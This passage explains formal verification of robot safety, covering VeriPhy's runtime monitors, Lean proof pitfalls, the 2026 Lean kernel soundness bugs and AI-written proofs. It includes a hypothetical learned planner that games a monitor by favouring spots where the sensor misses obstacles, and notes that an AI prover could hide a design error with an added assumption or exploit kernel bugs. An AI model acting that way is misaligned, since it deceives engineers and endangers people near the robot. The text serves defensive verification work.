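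VeriPhy turns the loop with both monitors and the fallback into machine code. Each prover does the part it is best at:

| Prover | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| KeYmaera X | The model is safe, and so is the loop with the monitors and the fallback |
| Isabelle/HOL | KeYmaera X's proof rules are sound, and so is the replacement of real numbers with machine numbers |
| HOL4 | A CakeML program carries out the loop correctly, and its machine code does the same as the program |

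The program uses 32-bit integers and stores each quantity as a lower and an upper bound, so a comparison can be true, false or unknown. For example, if d lies between 5.4 and 5.6 cm, the condition d ≥ 5.5 cm is unknown. The controller monitor treats "unknown" as a failure and stops the robot, and the plant monitor treats it as a violation. Limited precision can therefore cause an unnecessary stop, but it can't make an unsafe command pass.

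Measuring speeds in millimetres per second and times in milliseconds also helps, because distances come out in micrometres and εV is exactly 250 × 220 = 55,000. The largest distance in the experiments was 75 cm, or 750,000 micrometres, far below the limit of about two billion.

These bounds do not cover sensor error, though. The generated program treats every reading as exact by giving it equal lower and upper bounds. Bohrer and colleagues say wider bounds could in principle represent the uncertainty.

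KeYmaera X exports the loop's proof, which has about 200,000 steps, and a verified checker rechecks it. Running the checker inside Isabelle/HOL would have taken days, so Bohrer and colleagues rewrote its definitions by hand in HOL4 and compiled them with CakeML. The compiled checker takes 6.5 seconds.

That rewriting is now part of the trusted base. The other main items are these:

- The cores of HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL, about 12,000 lines in total. An error in Isabelle/HOL's core alone would not let a wrong safety proof through, because KeYmaera X's core would have to fail as well.
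- The parser that reads the exported proofs.
- The procedures that settle formulas about real numbers. Solvers that produce checkable proofs exist but were too slow.
- The functions that connect the program to the sensors, the motors and the untrusted controller. About 150 lines of HOL4 describe what they should do, but nobody proved that the drivers do it.
- Some form of memory protection that keeps the untrusted controller from changing the monitor's data. A kernel such as seL4 could provide this.

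The theorem also allows the program to stop with an error if it runs out of memory. On a robot this could be dangerous, because the motors may continue with their last command. An engineer would want motors that stop automatically when no new command arrives.

### The monitors on a real robot

Bohrer and colleagues tested the result on a GoPiGo3, a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi computer and a laser distance sensor. The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle and drove straight toward it at speeds between 10 and 25 cm/s.

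One of the two controllers stopped the robot in time, so the monitor never had to intervene. The other was deliberately faulty and accelerated to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped 2.6 cm from it. When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it and stopped near its final position. When the obstacle moved towards the robot, the robot stopped before reaching it.

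When the researchers simulated harsher conditions, large disturbances of the sensor readings set off the plant monitor, but small ones did not. Obstacles made to drive at the robot also set it off.

These runs are good evidence that the monitors are fast enough and do not stop the robot constantly. But they covered only one slow robot moving in a straight line, and such a robot rarely comes close to violating the assumptions of its physical model.

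### A simulated car that follows waypoints

In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) applied VeriPhy to a harder case, a car that steers and accelerates. They used the driving simulator AirSim rather than a physical vehicle. Other people wrote AirSim's physics, and it is more complicated than the physics in their model, so the model could fail to match it.

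A planner gives the car a series of waypoints, each with a curve leading to it and a range of permitted speeds. No car follows a curve exactly, so the model allows the car to be anywhere in a strip around the curve. In the tests, the tolerance was 1 m. The planner has to choose strips that are free of obstacles, because the theorems do not cover obstacles.

#### Slowing down in time

The car may exceed a waypoint's speed limit on the way there, as long as it can still slow down before it arrives. On a straight road, the distance it needs is

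```
vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − L²)/2B + tolerance
```

where v is its speed, a the acceleration it has chosen, T the time until its next decision, B its braking power and L the speed limit. For example, a car at constant speed with v = 10 m/s, L = 5 m/s, B = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s needs 1 + 7.5 + 1 = 9.5 m.

On a curve, the car may cut the corner along the shorter inner edge of the strip. The model therefore multiplies every term in the required distance except the tolerance by a factor that depends on the curve. For a radius of 10 m, the factor is 1.1², or 1.21, and the required distance rises to 11.3 m.

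KeYmaera X proved that the car's speed is within the permitted range whenever the car is within the tolerance of a waypoint. It also proved that, as long as the car is moving forwards and the waypoint is still ahead, some sequence of permitted accelerations takes the car to the waypoint at a permitted speed. In the proof, the car first brings its speed into the range and then holds it constant, so the distance to the waypoint keeps shrinking.

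People had to intervene 279 times in the safety proof and 589 times in the proof of progress, mostly to simplify formulas for the automatic procedures, but their main contribution was again finding the invariants. A new car with a different tolerance or reaction time doesn't need new proofs, because the theorems hold for all values of these constants.

#### How often the car left the model

Four controllers and an amateur human driver tried three courses. One controller could only steer hard left or hard right. The other three, set to different speeds, steered more gently the closer the car was to its path. The table gives the average speed and the share of plant-monitor checks that failed.

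| Driver | Rectangle | Tight turns | Large clover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left or right | 4.3 m/s, 36.8% | 3.8 m/s, 18.6% | Did not finish |
| Gentle steering, slow | 6.3 m/s, 8.2% | 4.0 m/s, 4.0% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| Gentle steering, medium | 7.2 m/s, 8.5% | 4.4 m/s, 6.8% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| Gentle steering, fast | 12.6 m/s, 14% | 4.7 m/s, 11% | 29.5 m/s, 66% |
| Human | 9.9 m/s, 41.3% | 9.7 m/s, 21.1% | 28.9 m/s, 48% |

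The controller monitor failed much less often, in 0.1% to 4.7% of checks, so most of the failures came from the physics rather than the commands.

Faster driving generally meant more violations of the model's assumptions. On the course with tight turns, the fast controller was 19% faster than the slow one, but its motion violated them almost three times as often. The controller that steered hard left or right was the slowest, yet it had more violations than any controller that steered gently.

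Bohrer and colleagues conclude that well-tuned controllers came close to full compliance on all three courses. That seems too generous for the clover course, where the proof's assumptions failed in two thirds of the checks. The car never broke the safety requirement there either, but for most of that drive the only evidence of this is the test itself, because the theorem did not apply.

A larger tolerance would reduce the number of violations, but the planner would then have to find wider obstacle-free strips. The tolerance in these tests also did not allow for sensor errors, because the simulator gave the software the car's exact position.

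### Quadcopter monitors in Coq

VeriPhy needs three provers and a trusted translation between two of them, whereas the VeriDrone project at the University of California, San Diego, did all its proofs in Coq. In *Towards Foundational Verification of Cyber-physical Systems*, Malecha, Ricketts and colleagues describe monitors that sit between a quadcopter's existing flight software and its motors.

The simplest one limits the speed v. If p is the acceleration that the flight software proposes, Δ the longest time between two checks and a′ the acceleration that the monitor passes on, then

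```
(v + p·Δ ≤ limit  ∧  a′ = p)   ∨   a′ = 0
```

Suppose the limit is 5 m/s, Δ is 0.1 s and the quadcopter is flying at 4.8 m/s. A proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² passes, because the speed would reach at most 4.9 m/s before the next check. A proposed acceleration of 4 m/s² could take the quadcopter to 5.2 m/s, so the monitor sets the acceleration to zero instead.

A fallback is safe only with respect to the property in its theorem. Zero acceleration keeps a quadcopter within a speed limit, but a quadcopter heading for a wall at constant speed will eventually hit it. The corridor robot is an easy case because it can nearly always stand still safely, whereas a quadcopter that switches off its motors falls.

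Malecha and colleagues proved theorems for reversing and combining such monitors. Reversing a monitor for an upper speed limit gives one for a lower limit, and combining several monitors keeps the quadcopter inside a box. Boxes can be combined into more complicated shapes, such as all the space more than 10 feet from the pilot, including the space above. The full equations of flight contain sines and cosines, so the box monitor also keeps the quadcopter nearly upright, where its motion is easier to predict.

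KeYmaera X has a built-in rule for proving invariants of differential equations. In Coq, the researchers had to prove this rule from the definition of a derivative. Several of their early versions were wrong for subtle reasons, and they noticed only when they tried to finish the proof.

Using a single logic avoids translations but requires more manual work. Bohrer and colleagues point out that VeriDrone does not generate monitors automatically and that its machine code is unverified. Malecha and colleagues can reason about C code inside their model and suggest compiling it with CompCert. For difficult arithmetic, they sometimes call SMT solvers whose answers Coq does not check.

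They had also begun to prove that only disturbances such as wind can make the quadcopter leave its permitted area. Sensor errors were still an open problem, and the monitors assume that the quadcopter knows its exact state. Their overview contains no flight data comparable to the failure rates for the simulated car, so it is hard to judge how often a real flight would satisfy these assumptions.

### What monitors can miss

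Suppose the corridor robot has stopped, and someone pushes a trolley at it from 60 cm away at 1 m/s. At the next three checks, 220 ms apart, the distance is 38 cm, 16 cm and less than zero. The robot's speed is zero, so the plant monitor only requires that d⁺ is not negative. It accepts the first two readings and raises the alarm when the trolley hits the robot.

A stricter monitor could compare each reading with the distance the model predicts and allow a difference of, say, 5 cm. It would raise the alarm when a trolley moving at 1 m/s was 38 cm away. That leaves 0.38 seconds, which is still not enough for a robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s to get out of the way. The monitor would also stop the robot whenever somebody moved the obstacle further away.

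False readings can be worse because they may never cause an alarm. If the distance sensor gets stuck at 40 cm, both monitors accept every command and reading while the robot drives into the wall. A stricter monitor that compares readings with the robot's speed would detect this, because a robot driving at full speed should get 5 cm closer every 200 ms. But if the laser passes through a glass door and measures the wall behind it, the distance shrinks at exactly the right rate, so this check can't reveal the door. The robot needs a different kind of sensor, such as ultrasound or a bumper switch.

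Monitors also check only the quantities in the model. The GoPiGo3's sensor has a field of view of 25°, and the corridor model includes only the distance straight ahead, so neither monitor would detect a child who runs into the robot from the side.

### Can a proof guarantee anything about the physical world?

VeriPhy guarantees that the robot does not collide, provided the physical model holds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. It calls for a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. For the corridor robot, these would be the equations of motion, the condition d ≥ 0 and KeYmaera X.

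Their main argument is that testing is not enough for dangerous systems. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. But conditions can change, for example if other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. An attacker will also look for situations the testers missed.

They compare this with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

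#### The case against

Sceptics answer that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has adequate models of the things that matter most. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, that a specification for automated medical research could limit how harmful a newly designed molecule may be. Checking that limit would require a model of what an unknown molecule does in the human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, a major achievement at the time. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

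Even a perfect model needs accurate data about the current state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the laws of physics alone do not determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. Similarly, a perfect model of a robot's braking is of little use if nobody has measured how slippery the floor is.

The sceptics add that a proof describes a design, not a particular machine. Someone still has to check that each robot has the right brakes, sensor and version of the code, and keep checking as parts wear out.

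They are also unconvinced by the comparison with bridges. Design rules work well for engineers who want the bridge to stand, but someone who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and exploit what the rules leave out. The same problem can arise with robots that learn. A planner trained to deliver crates quickly might learn to favor places where the sensor often misses obstacles, because the monitor lets it drive at full speed when no obstacle is detected. The planner would then be dangerous even though it followed every rule of the model.

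#### Replies, and a calculation

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The waypoint study supports this point. Its researchers had written down their physical assumptions, so they could measure how often the assumptions failed.

A model can also leave open what isn't known. For example, it can allow for everything people might do instead of predicting what they will do. The collision theorems by Mitsch and colleagues treat moving obstacles this way, but they require the robot to keep a larger distance from them.

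Uncertainty about the model can enter the guarantee as a number too. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most q in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

```
(1 − q)ⁿ
```

A robot that makes five decisions a second makes 144,000 in an eight-hour day. The guarantee for the whole day is only 87% if q is one in a million, but 99.99% if q is one in a billion.

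Engineers still have to estimate q. To be 95% confident that it is below one in a billion, they would need about three billion steps without a violation, which would take one robot 19 years of continuous driving. A thousand robots could do it in a week, but only if they all worked in conditions like those the guarantee is meant to cover. Testing is therefore still necessary with a proof, but the tests have to establish that the model is right rather than that the robot never collides. This is often easier to measure because a monitor can check the model several times a second.

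Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be a serious danger, the world must be predictable enough to model. That may be true, but the model might be a huge neural network that nobody can read or verify. They themselves expect people may sometimes have to choose between an accurate model and one they can understand.

Whether a proof about the model also holds for the physical robot seems to depend on the claim. Whether a slow robot will stop before it reaches a wall depends on a few quantities over the next second, all of which engineers can measure. But a claim that a household robot will never harm anyone would have to cover medicine, children, pets and hot food, and it isn't even clear how to write the specification.

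#### The Safeguarded AI programme

The most direct attempt to put the proposal into practice is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple led at first. It started in 2024 to use advanced AI in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems in November 2025, because general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme instead expanded its tools for writing models and proofs, originally meant for the control of physical systems, to also cover software, computer hardware and other areas. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first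 demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

Nora Ammann has since taken over as programme director. Her revised plan of May 2026, set out in *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million from the cancelled part to the tools and describes international agreement on a gatekeeper as less likely than before. The plan focuses first on cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also mentions microelectronics as a likely early application.

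Dalrymple's stated reason for ARIA's change was that he wanted results sooner, and he said feedback comes much faster in information technology. ARIA did not cite the difficulty of modelling the world, although a firewall is much easier to model than a street. Even Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, although he doesn't consider it a substitute for other AI safety work.

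So far, progress has been faster on proofs than on world models. Language models now write many of the proofs and certificates that people used to write by hand, as in the studies by Stein and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues, but in both studies people supplied the description of the world. The Safeguarded AI programme is due to end in late 2027, and its intended applications still include physical systems such as power grids. Ammann also lists runtime monitoring among the programme's goals, meaning software that checks whether new observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment. VeriPhy's plant monitor already performs this check for a single distance in a corridor.

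## What a passing check leaves open, and proofs written by AI

VeriPhy's plant monitor can detect that a floor is more slippery than the model allows, but not that the safety theorem's proof has a gap or that the theorem means something different from what the engineers intended. Lean can accept a file with either fault. People used to notice many such faults while writing proofs, but AI systems now write proofs of millions of lines that nobody reads in full, so anyone who relies on such a proof has to look for the faults deliberately.

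### Unfinished proofs

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem shorter (v b : ℝ) (hv : 0 ≤ v) (hb : 0 < b) :
    v ^ 2 / (2 * b) ≤ v / b := by
  sorry

theorem can_stop (v b d : ℝ) (hv : 0 ≤ v) (hb : 0 < b)
    (room : v / b ≤ d) : v ^ 2 / (2 * b) ≤ d :=
  le_trans (shorter v b hv hb) room

#print axioms can_stop
```

A robot needs a distance of v²/2b to brake from speed v. The lemma `shorter` compares this distance with v/b, which is the braking time, and the inequality holds only up to 2 m/s. A robot with v = 4 m/s and b = 1 m/s² needs 8 m to stop, but according to `can_stop`, 4 m is enough.

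Lean prints a warning for `shorter` but none for `can_stop`, and in a large project the two may be in different files. In the editor, two blue check marks next to a theorem mean that the kernel has accepted its proof. According to The Lean Language Reference, they appear even when the proof uses an unfinished lemma. The last line of the code reveals the unfinished proof by listing every axiom that `can_stop` depends on, including `sorryAx`, which Lean adds wherever someone writes `sorry`.

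### Added axioms

Suppose an engineer wants to assume that a distance sensor is accurate to 5 cm, and writes:

```lean
axiom sensor_accurate (d reading : ℝ) : |d - reading| ≤ 0.05
```

The axiom applies to any two real numbers, not just to a distance and its reading. For 0 and 1 it gives 1 ≤ 0.05, and from that contradiction Lean can prove anything, including that the robot never hits a wall. Such a proof contains no `sorry`, but `#print axioms` lists `sensor_accurate` next to Lean's standard axioms. The reader then has to judge whether the axiom is true, and trying to derive a contradiction from it is a good first test. Making the assumption a hypothesis of the theorem, like `speed` and `time` in the corridor theorem, is usually safer, because everyone who reads the statement then sees it.

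Researchers also add axioms openly, to save work. An example is Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, which concerns a method for training networks that compress observations, such as camera images, into N numbers. Let z be the true state of the scene, z′ its state a moment later and h(z) the network's numbers. Training pulls h(z) and h(z′) together while keeping the numbers spread out like independent Gaussian variables. Suppose the true state variables are also independent and Gaussian, and each one moves to ρ times its old value plus independent noise. Then

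```
average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖²  ≥  2(1 − ρ)N
```

with equality only if h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. A perfectly trained network has therefore recovered the true state, apart from the choice of axes. This is because a linear function of the state keeps a correlation of ρ from one moment to the next, while a quadratic one keeps only ρ² and a cubic one ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, so any nonlinear part of h makes the average distance larger than necessary.

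The paper states that Lean has verified all its proofs "modulo standard background lemmas axiomatized from the literature". Lean's kernel has confirmed that the theorems follow from those lemmas, but the paper assumes the lemmas without proof. A file can do this without containing any `sorry`. This is reasonable because background results can take longer to prove than the new theorem, as they did for the humanoid's tilt estimator. But someone has to copy each lemma with all its conditions, and the textbook may have left one out. If Mejari and colleagues had added Ljung's lemma about recovering noise as an axiom instead of trying to prove it, their counterexample would have contradicted the axiom.

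The hypotheses of a theorem need the same attention as its axioms. Klindt and colleagues also prove that a robot can plan just as well with the network's numbers as with the true state, provided that rotating the state does not change the cost. Such a cost can depend only on how far the state is from the origin. A penalty for hitting a shelf on the left does not meet this condition, because rotating the state would move the robot away from the shelf.

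### Wrong definitions and impossible assumptions

Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 100 − 120 is 0. An engineer who measures positions in whole centimetres could write this:

```lean
def clearance (wall robot : ℕ) : ℕ := wall - robot

theorem never_inside (wall robot : ℕ) : 0 ≤ clearance wall robot :=
  Nat.zero_le _
```

The theorem holds for every pair of positions, even when the robot is 20 cm inside the wall. `#print axioms` doesn't reveal the error, because the proof is valid and only the definition is wrong. Trying the definition on a case with a known answer does reveal it. `#eval clearance 100 120` prints 0, but the engineer would expect −20. A more thorough test is to try to prove that a known collision violates the safety condition, and with this definition that can't be proved.

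Assumptions can also contradict each other. The next theorem requires the robot to keep moving at 0.2 m/s or more, and also to be parked at step 100:

```lean
theorem never_collides (v d : ℕ → ℝ) (cruise : ∀ k, 0.2 ≤ v k)
    (parked : v 100 = 0) (k : ℕ) : 0 ≤ d k := by
  have moving := cruise 100
  rw [parked] at moving
  norm_num at moving
```

The distance d doesn't appear in the assumptions, so the theorem would also hold with "the robot is inside the wall" as its conclusion. In a real project, the two assumptions might be hundreds of lines apart and written by different people. Lecture notes from a mini-course at VIASM (2026) in Hanoi warn that "sorry-free" does not mean "assumption-free", and recommend asking whether anything can satisfy the hypotheses. The best answer is a concrete example. For the corridor theorem, the run from 0.25 m to 0.15 m to 0.05 m, followed by a stop, satisfies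 every hypothesis. A robot that never moves would also satisfy them, but a moving robot is better evidence that the theorem is useful.

### The Lean kernel bug of July 2026

None of these tests helps if the kernel accepts a bad proof. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the famous Collatz conjecture about whole numbers. The file contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains what went wrong.

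The bug concerned nested types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To process such a type, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary one. If the original type had a parameter that none of its data used, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An author could put an ill-formed expression there and use it to prove a contradiction. Lean would then accept any theorem, for example that a robot 1 cm from a wall can drive towards it for a minute without touching it.

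Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that prepares code for the kernel rejected the bad expression. The file needed a small program that ran inside Lean and sent the definition to the kernel directly. Three days after Kumar's publication, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later.

Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. The user writes the theorem's statement in a separate file, and comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it and has the kernel check it again against that statement. But according to the release note *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference, the bug worked even with comparator, which then relied on the same kernel.

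de Moura stresses that the error was in the program and not in Lean's logic. The logic itself is on fairly firm ground. Researchers already knew that it is consistent exactly if ordinary set theory is consistent together with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinite set. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved that the two systems also have the same theorems in second-order arithmetic, a language that can express statements about whole numbers and real numbers.

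#### What a second checker adds

Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust. That version didn't have the same bug as Lean's kernel, but it had a different one, and the file put the expression that Lean's kernel ignored where nanoda would accept it. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, so the current version would have rejected the file. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developer had ported that part of the code.

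More bugs came to light that summer, mostly because researchers had AI systems search for them. The table is based on the release notes *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference, and on the account of Kumar's file. All five bugs made it possible to prove `False`, but only with deliberately constructed input. The developers have fixed them.

| Release with the fix | Fault | What would have exposed a false proof |
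|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A malicious program could mislead the kernel if both ran in the same process | comparator |
| 28 July | The kernel skipped an argument of a nested type (Kumar's file) | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 14 September | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | nanoda |
| 14 September | The kernel let a malformed expression through a check instead of rejecting it | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
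| 14 September | A counter in Lean's memory management overflowed | Any kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime system |

Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is sceptical about second checkers. He wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel. He compares storing proofs for them to towing a spare car that then doesn't start either. Two days later, de Moura reported more kernel bugs, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with an AI system for cybersecurity. The second checker nanoda caught them all. This doesn't strictly refute Paulson, since nobody had tried to use those bugs to pass off a false theorem, but it shows that a second kernel would have stopped someone who tried.

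*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean, all of which run with the command `lake check --paranoid`. One of them, con-leche, has a Lean proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Another, con-ron, is a Rust version of con-leche with a proof that it refines the original algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler could break con-leche, but the Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same bug. Some circularity remains, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche.

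For an engineering team that writes its own proofs in good faith, kernel bugs are probably among the smaller risks. They matter more when a proof comes from someone with a reason to cheat, and The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. Joachim Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. In Kumar's case, people who read the file could see the trick. One party to a wager described in *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* expects that within a year a false proof will survive inspection by both people and AI.

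### Reading the words "checked in Lean"

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard suggests four questions to ask about such claims in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The right-hand column applies them to an invented example, in which a company claims to have verified in Lean that its delivery robot never hits anyone.

| Question | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the claim in words? | Find out what "hit" means in the file, whether people can move in the model, and what the theorem assumes about sensors and brakes |
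| Does the code compile? | Build it on another computer, inside a sandbox |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Look for `sorry` and added axioms, and write the statement in a separate file for comparator |
| Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel? | Run current versions of several independent kernels |

The first question can be hard to answer. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would notice this quickly. But when the company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of the difficult ones.

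Sometimes a paper's code doesn't state its main claim. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so. Similarly, a robotics paper might claim that a robot is safe while its Lean file proves only a lemma about braking distances.

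Compiling a proof can be difficult too. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He couldn't check that it compiled until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

### Bugs in verified systems

A file can pass all these tests even though the program that people run has errors. For the 2017 paper *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

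| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved program to the network, disks and other software | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

The study found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered. It is old and its sample of three research systems is small, but robots have plenty of connecting code. VeriPhy trusts the functions that read the distance sensor and command the motors. If a new sensor driver returned centimetres where the old one returned millimetres, a distance of 40 cm would reach the controller as 4 cm, and the robot would stop needlessly. The opposite mistake would make it drive into the wall. The theorem would still be true in both cases. Engineers should therefore test the connecting code especially hard, with wrong units, missing messages and repeated readings.

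A similar case from April 2026 involved code written by AI. Ten agents had built and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. A bug hunt described in *who watches the watchers*, on the blog kirancodes, found a memory error in Lean's C++ runtime system. The proofs about lean-zip had assumed that the runtime system worked. A robot controller compiled from Lean would depend on it in the same way.

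### What AI systems can prove about programs

Proving things about a program used to take far more work than writing it. *We have proof automation now* (Adam Langley, 2026) cites a retrospective on seL4, whose developers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. HELIX needed 80,000 lines of Coq for one stopping-distance check.

Early language models helped little. One study tried GPT-3.5 on 579 theorems from Verdi, and 520 attempts ended in errors. The model often had the right outline, such as a proof by induction, but got the details of each case wrong. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) tested newer models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, on Verdi again and on 187 theorems about Haskell's basic library, which another tool had translated into Rocq.

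Their main experiment varied the context given to the models along with the theorem. This could be the earlier part of the same file, the statements of definitions and lemmas from other files, or both. Either kind of context improved the results considerably. The models did much better on short proofs, though they occasionally produced proofs of more than 20 tactics. Some proofs were shorter and cleverer than the human originals, but some failed attempts repeated one tactic over and over. Performance also differed between the two projects, so good results on one kind of program may not carry over to another.

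The lemmas from other files were the ones the human proof had used, which is a substantial hint. A new robot controller has no earlier proof to take them from, so choosing the right lemmas is part of the work.

Newer systems search for lemmas themselves. Yao tested models on 423 specifications in Lean. For each one, the model had to write a program and prove that the program meets the specification. It could search mathlib, run Lean and correct its mistakes. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of the tasks with up to 50 model calls per task. Most of the progress seems to have come from letting models check and correct their attempts, because scores in the benchmark's original, simpler set-up had barely changed between generations of closed American models.

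Yao also tried having one agent direct several others, each making its own attempt. The better of two such designs solved a wider range of moderately difficult tasks at lower cost. A single agent working without interruption did better on the hardest tasks. The benchmark is now nearly too easy for the best models, and Yao calls for harder tasks from modern code. The benchmark does not test whether a model can write the specification, since every task supplies one.

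On robots themselves, the closest results are the planning programs and control certificates from earlier sections.

The checker con-leche shows what AI can do on critical software. Claude wrote the program and its consistency proof under close supervision by Breitner. Lean's developers announced con-leche's release eleven weeks after Breitner's first experiments, which used a different design. By then, Mario Carneiro's project to verify lean4lean had been under way for years. According to de Moura, con-leche checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using fewer processor instructions than the official kernel.

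#### Proofs of millions of lines

The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and has roughly 500,000 lines, according to Thomas Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Anthropic's AI wrote the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, according to their report *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Breitner writes that Con-leche was one of the checkers they used.

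An AI system working at the speed of the Fermat project would take less than two hours to write as many lines as HELIX has. This comparison overstates the AI's productivity, because its proofs tend to be much longer than necessary. A version of Alpöge's proof with only 76,000 lines appeared five days after his release. Michael Rubinstein also checked this version, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Even so, the length of a proof is unlikely to remain the main obstacle to verifying a robot's software.

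### Does the difficulty move to the specification?

If proofs come to require little human effort, the remaining work should consist mostly of deciding what to prove and which physical assumptions to make. The seL4 figures give a rough idea of the effect. Each hour of design and implementation required about ten hours of proof, for a total of eleven. If AI cut the proof hours by a factor of a hundred, the total would fall to 1.1 hours, and eliminating the remaining proof work would save only another 9%.

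Langley, who used language models to build a decompression program in Lean, points out that once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains. He mentions two exceptions. A badly organised proof may be hard to repair when the code changes, and a complicated one may use up the computer's memory. AI should help with repairs, which were a problem for the SAMS team. Memory is still a problem for proofs as large as the one for Fermat's Last Theorem.

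The Riemann hypothesis is a favourable case for proofs that take little effort to produce, because its statement is short, mathematicians have studied it since 1859, and mathlib already contained the definitions it needs. By contrast, somebody has to write a delivery robot's safety condition for that particular robot, and few other people may ever read it.

A successful proof is some evidence that a theorem was stated correctly. In the Xena Project post, Buzzard argues that the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups is that Axiom's system proved it, because a misstated theorem of that kind would most likely be false. A proof is weaker evidence for a robot's safety condition. If the condition is too strict, the proof fails and somebody investigates, but if it is too weak, like `never_inside`, the proof succeeds, and an AI system will find it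 quickly.

People also learned from failed proofs, which revealed the errors in the SAMS braking formula and in the original dynamic window algorithm. An AI system that runs into such an error could report it, but it could also add an assumption that hides it. Cao and colleagues prevented this by letting their model change only the proof, not the statement. A team that does the same still has to read the reports of failed attempts, because these may be the only sign that the robot's design is wrong.

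AI that writes proofs quickly can also help engineers improve specifications. An engineer can ask for twenty small theorems about a definition, for example that a known collision counts as unsafe, that a parked robot counts as safe, and that at least one moving robot satisfies all the assumptions. Few teams would have spent weeks on such checks when people had to write every proof. Engineers could also use more realistic models. Mitsch and colleagues had to prove separate theorems for sensor errors, weak brakes and freely chosen accelerations. With AI writing the proofs, a team could add a sloping floor or a heavy load to the model and have the theorem proved again the same day.

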